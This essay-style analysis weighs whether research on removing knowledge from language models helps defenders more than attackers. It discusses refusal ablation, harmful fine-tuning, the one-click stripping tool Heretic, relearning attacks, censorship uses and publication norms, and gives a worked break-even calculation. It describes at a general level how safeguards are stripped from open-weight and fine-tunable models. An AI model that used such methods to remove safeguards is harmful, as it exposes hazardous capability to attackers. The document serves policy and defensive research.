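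That answer assumes that each attacker has to restore the knowledge themselves. With an open-weight model, one capable person can restore it and upload the result for everyone else. Making recovery harder therefore protects an open-weight model only if it deters everyone who might share a restored copy. Most older unlearning methods are far too weak for that, since training on a handful of examples undoes them. The answer is stronger for closed models, whose customers can't share edited copies.

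### Removal as a tool for censors

Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that the methods that make a model follow human values will enforce whatever values the person in charge selects. They are concerned with censorship and manipulation, mainly by governments and the companies that train models, rather than with attackers who strip refusals or look for weapons knowledge.

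They give examples for each stage of a model's development. Chinese companies filter politically sensitive material out of training data. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. After training, a system prompt can change a model's behaviour at almost no cost. Elon Musk's company xAI apparently used one to move its chatbot Grok towards Musk's political views.

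Ball and Hackemann compare these interventions by cost and by how deeply they change the model. Filtering the training data is expensive but changes what the model knows. Post-training is cheaper and its effects last, although other people can remove them with further training. A system prompt takes moments to change but doesn't affect what the model knows.

Durable removal would be as deep as filtering but cheaper, because it is a late edit. A developer would want to use it on hazardous biology, and a government might want to use it to suppress knowledge of a massacre. Refusal ablation could instead help people get around censorship, since someone who downloads a model that refuses political questions could make it answer them, provided the knowledge is still there. Ball and Hackemann describe, without endorsing it, a libertarian view that treats ways around a model's safeguards as insurance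 for freedom, much like the VPNs people use to get past internet censorship.

Ball and Hackemann also consider the objection that their warning is exaggerated. Governments can censor AI without these methods, for instance by banning foreign models, and courts in liberal democracies limit what governments can demand. They do not want alignment research to stop, because they think models without it would do serious harm. They ask for competition between developers, outside audits and standard tests for suppressed information.

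More durable unlearning should help a developer guarding against biological weapons more than it helps a censor. A censor mostly needs to influence ordinary users, who never edit a model, and refusals and filters already do that well. The developer has to stop the few people who will edit it. More durable unlearning would still hinder dissidents who share edited copies of an officially approved model.

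### Uses for models without refusals

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann develops Heretic, the removal tool whose name appears as a tag on many stripped models. Weidmann calls safety training "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that removing it only turns a model into "an answering machine". On this view, a model's willingness to answer is weak evidence of what its user intends.

Models refuse some requests that professionals make for their work. Security testers imitate attackers with their clients' permission, and researchers who study a model's biases may need to see replies that safety training suppresses. Hugging Face's investigators also met refusals after an attack by an AI agent, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in July in *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*. They could use GLM-5.2 unmodified, so their case supports permissive open-weight models more than it supports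 stripping safety training.

The need for such models also doesn't settle how people should get them. Hugging Face supplies them free to everyone, which the cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward thinks calls for a conversation with the company. A security firm could instead strip the safety training from its own copy of a model, or use a service that verifies its customers. Verification would exclude some honest people, such as independent researchers with no employer to vouch for them.

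For some professionals, stripping safety training may not be the best way to get a useful model. In David and Gervais's small experiment, training on similar tasks helped far more, although that result is weaker evidence about people whose requests models usually refuse.

Arditi, whose research established the basis for refusal ablation, is also undecided. "I honestly feel a bit torn," Arditi told Stokel-Walker in November 2026, for an article on whether Hugging Face should host stripped models. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues wrote that the risk of misuse might be fairly low at the time, but warned that it could become significant in the near future as models improved.

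### A break-even calculation

These disagreements are partly about amounts, and a simple calculation can show which amounts matter. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not an estimate of real harm.

Suppose the expected harm from a model is s × k. Here s is the chance that its safeguards fall, and k is the hazardous capability that remains in the model to be exposed. Research on removal methods has two effects. It raises the chance that safeguards fall by Δs, because attackers can use the methods on refusals. It also lets developers remove a share f of the hazardous capability. The research protects people on balance if

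(s + Δs) × k × (1 − f) < s × k

Dividing both sides by k and rearranging gives the share that developers have to remove:

f > Δs / (s + Δs)

If safeguards already fail almost every time, attackers have little to gain from the research. With s = 0.95 and Δs = 0.05, removal has to eliminate only 0.05/1.00, or 5%, of the hazardous capability to offset that gain. If safeguards usually hold but the research makes them much weaker, removal has to eliminate much more of it. With s = 0.2 and Δs = 0.3, the share is 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

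Suppose developers remove 80% of the capability, and relearning then restores nine tenths of what they removed. That brings back 72 of the 80 percentage points, so only 8% of the original capability stays removed. That recovery rate is pessimistic for the newest methods but fairly realistic for older ones.

| | Weak safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that safeguards fall, before and after the research | 0.95, 1.00 | 0.20, 0.50 |
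| Removal needed to break even | 5% | 60% |
| Expected harm before the research | 0.95k | 0.20k |
| After the research, with 80% removed | 0.20k | 0.10k |
| After relearning, with 8% removed | 0.92k | 0.46k |

If the removal lasts, the research reduces expected harm whether safeguards were weak or strong. If the model relearns the removed knowledge, the research still lowers expected harm by about 3% where safeguards were weak, but more than doubles it where they were strong.

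The case for research on removal is stronger the easier it already is to strip refusals, because less protection is left to lose. If defences such as INSEP one day made refusals hard to remove, publishing a way to defeat them would do much more harm.

### Who can edit the model

Current open-weight models resemble the case with weak safeguards. In Anthropic's simulated attack, a trick that left GLM-5.3's weights unchanged made it comply in 46 of 50 attempts, and refusal ablation made it comply in all 50. If those rates are used as the chances before and after ablation, s = 0.92 and Δs = 0.08, so developers would have to remove 8% of the hazardous capability to break even. Harmful fine-tuning would probably have brought compliance close to 100% without ablation, in which case developers would have to remove less than 8%.

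Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test by 9.5 points, about 10% of the 90.5 it would otherwise have scored. If test points measured hazard, that reduction would be just enough for a model with safeguards like GLM-5.3's. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because test points don't measure hazard directly and the two figures come from different models.

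Only the developer can edit a closed model's weights, so published editing methods leave s almost unchanged, while the developer can still use them to lower k. When Δs is close to zero, almost any removal is a gain. Even hiding knowledge helps somewhat, although a well-designed prompt may bring some of it back.

A fine-tuning service weakens this advantage. When Song and colleagues used OpenAI's service to make GPT-4o unlearn its refusals, the share of unsafe replies rose from 7.7% to 17.0%. If s equals these shares before and after the attack, the developer would have to remove about 55% of the hazardous capability to compensate. But the developer can also start checking customers' data for refusals, which lowers s again for every customer at once, though it can't do this if someone steals the weights.

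Whether better removal methods help defenders more than attackers depends more on who can edit a model than on how well the methods work. The same published method might have almost no effect on a closed model, leave today's open-weight models slightly more vulnerable, and ruin the safeguards of a future open-weight model whose developer had found a way to make refusals last.

### Which improvements attackers can use

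The size of Δs also depends on the method. Progress on general methods, such as projection and negative preference optimization, can help an attacker remove refusals. Filtering the training data affects what a model learns during training, so an attacker who has downloaded a finished model would have to train a new one from scratch to use it. Δs is therefore zero for filtering, and any lasting reduction in hazardous capability counts as a gain.

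This strengthens Siddiqui and colleagues' case for controlling the training data of open-weight models. They recommend it because it withstands tampering, but it also gives attackers nothing to reuse. They acknowledge that, in practice, a developer has to identify almost every document that contributes to a dangerous ability. If the ability survives, the developer has to correct the data and pay to train the model again.

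Among the general methods, making edits more persistent mainly helps developers, since temporary edits are enough for attackers. Making edits more precise helps both. Developers can remove dangerous virology while leaving more of the harmless biology intact, and attackers can remove refusals without damaging the abilities they want to exploit. The harm from greater precision is probably small, since careful attackers can already strip refusals with little loss of ability.

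Research on attacks can also carry over from one target to another. Łucki and colleagues used a technique much like refusal ablation to recover biology knowledge that models had unlearned, and the result mainly helped defenders. Without such tests, developers might release models believing that f was 80% when it was 8%.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula includes only harm. It leaves out what vaccine researchers lose when unlearning damages a model's knowledge of related biology, and what security testers gain from a model that answers them. A removal could pass the break-even point and still be a net loss once these effects are included.

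It also treats each model as the only one available, although attackers can choose among many. Suppose a developer removes 80% of a model's hazardous capability. If another stripped model has 95% of the original capability, the best capability available to attackers falls by only 5%. One developer's removal of hazardous knowledge therefore protects people mainly when its model is well ahead of other open-weight models, or when the developers of those models also remove such knowledge.

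s also does not distinguish between attackers. A specialist may be able to strip almost any open-weight model, while a beginner depends on a convenient tool or a ready-made copy. If one attacker in ten is a specialist who always succeeds, and the others succeed a tenth of the time, the average chance of success is 0.19. If an easy tool then raises the beginners' chance to 0.45, the average rises to about 0.5, close to the case with strong safeguards, even though the specialists' chance has not changed. Whether that matters depends on what beginners could do with the answers. They might lack the skill to carry out an attack on a laboratory or a company, though the model might supply it.

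Finally, hazardous capability doesn't fall in proportion to the amount of knowledge removed. Removing one essential step of a plan could make the rest useless, while removing a tenth of the facts on a test might make no practical difference.

### What researchers should publish

People who publish removal methods often argue that the methods add little to what attackers already have. Arditi and colleagues, for example, concluded in their ethics statement that their method did not substantially change the risk of releasing model weights. They saw a benefit in publishing, because scientific agreement on how weak current safeguards are would inform policy and later research.

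Brugere and colleagues make a similar argument for INSEP. Their paper contains no new attack, and they point out that people can already remove refusals with a one-click tool. They admit that their tests could help an attacker choose a target by showing that several published defences protect some models poorly. They published the results anyway, because developers would otherwise rely on defences that don't work. They did not release any of the models they had defended or attacked.

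Both statements are more specific than many in the field. Ball and Hackemann cite an analysis of impact statements at a major AI conference in 2020, which found that most authors discussed impacts superficially and focused on the benefits. They also criticise the guidelines of ICML, another leading conference, for accepting a single standard sentence when the consequences of the work are well established.

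In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) give the best answer to the claim that a publication adds little. They accept that publication matters less if attackers would have discovered the method themselves. But they reject the excuse that other researchers will soon publish the same thing, or that earlier papers have already revealed most of it. If everyone reasons this way, each paper seems harmless, but together the papers make misuse steadily easier. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

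Shevlane and Dafoe warned that a paper without practical tools often leads to further work that makes the method easier to apply. The history of refusal ablation fits this warning. Arditi and colleagues described their contribution as marginal in June 2024. According to Brugere and colleagues, a tutorial from the same month popularised the technique and later tools automated it. By 2026, the resulting one-click tool had become a reason to think that further publication would do little harm.

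The history doesn't show that keeping the 2024 paper secret would have protected many people. Harmful fine-tuning was already cheap, and someone else might well have found such a simple calculation. Later tools probably had more effect on who could strip safety training from a model than on whether it could be done at all. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to be most useful to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a method but could not have discovered it. A one-click tool extends that zone to people with very little skill.

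Shevlane and Dafoe also explain why norms from computer security may not suit AI. Security researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the manufacturer time to prepare a fix. This works because programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks and distribute the fix automatically. Other weaknesses can't be fixed this way. In 2003, for example, a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. Owners had no simple and complete defence short of replacing the whole lock system.

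Developers of closed models can add protections after release. OpenAI, for example, can protect every customer's model by adding a check to its fine-tuning service. A researcher who finds a weakness there therefore has good reason to tell the company before publishing, and Song and colleagues did report theirs to OpenAI. The developer of an open-weight model can use the findings to protect its next release, but cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Advance warning does little for those copies, although it could still help with a model that is about to come out.

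Researchers can publish some parts of their work and withhold others. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish several levels of disclosure, from general findings through detailed results, code and data to trained models and easy-to-use tools. For removal methods, much of the defensive value is in the aggregate results, from which developers and governments can learn that refusals are weak and which defences fail. Releasing a stripped model adds little to that knowledge but gives an unskilled attacker everything except the hardware. Whether to release code is harder to judge, because other researchers need it to check results and to test new defences against the removal method.

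### Which work to advance first

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) offer a principle for deciding what to fund or release first. Because some technologies reduce the risks of others, as low-emission energy does for fossil fuels, they propose that governments and other funders influence the order in which technologies arrive. In a forum announcement of the paper, they trace the concept to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. People usually use the concept to argue for speeding up work that reduces risk and slowing down work that increases it.

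A removal algorithm can serve either defenders or attackers, so the principle is easier to apply to particular projects than to methods. Better filtering of training data, edits that survive relearning and tests that detect hidden knowledge all help defenders more than attackers. Funders have less reason to support a project whose main result is an easier way to strip refusals, unless developers need it to test a defence.

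The principle requires someone to predict what a technology will do and to have some influence over its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible, and that the approach can help even after a harmful technology has spread widely. Refusal stripping has already spread widely, and nobody can withdraw the existing tools, but researchers can still decide whether to publish an attack on a new defence before other developers have had time to improve the defence.

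Timing is harder to influence when people improve removal methods for unrelated reasons, such as protecting privacy or reducing bias. Restricting that work to stop attackers would sacrifice clear benefits, and attackers already have other good ways to strip safety training. Funders could do more by paying for experiments that train large models on filtered data. These experiments require training a model from scratch, which few academic groups can afford, and they give attackers no new way to remove refusals.
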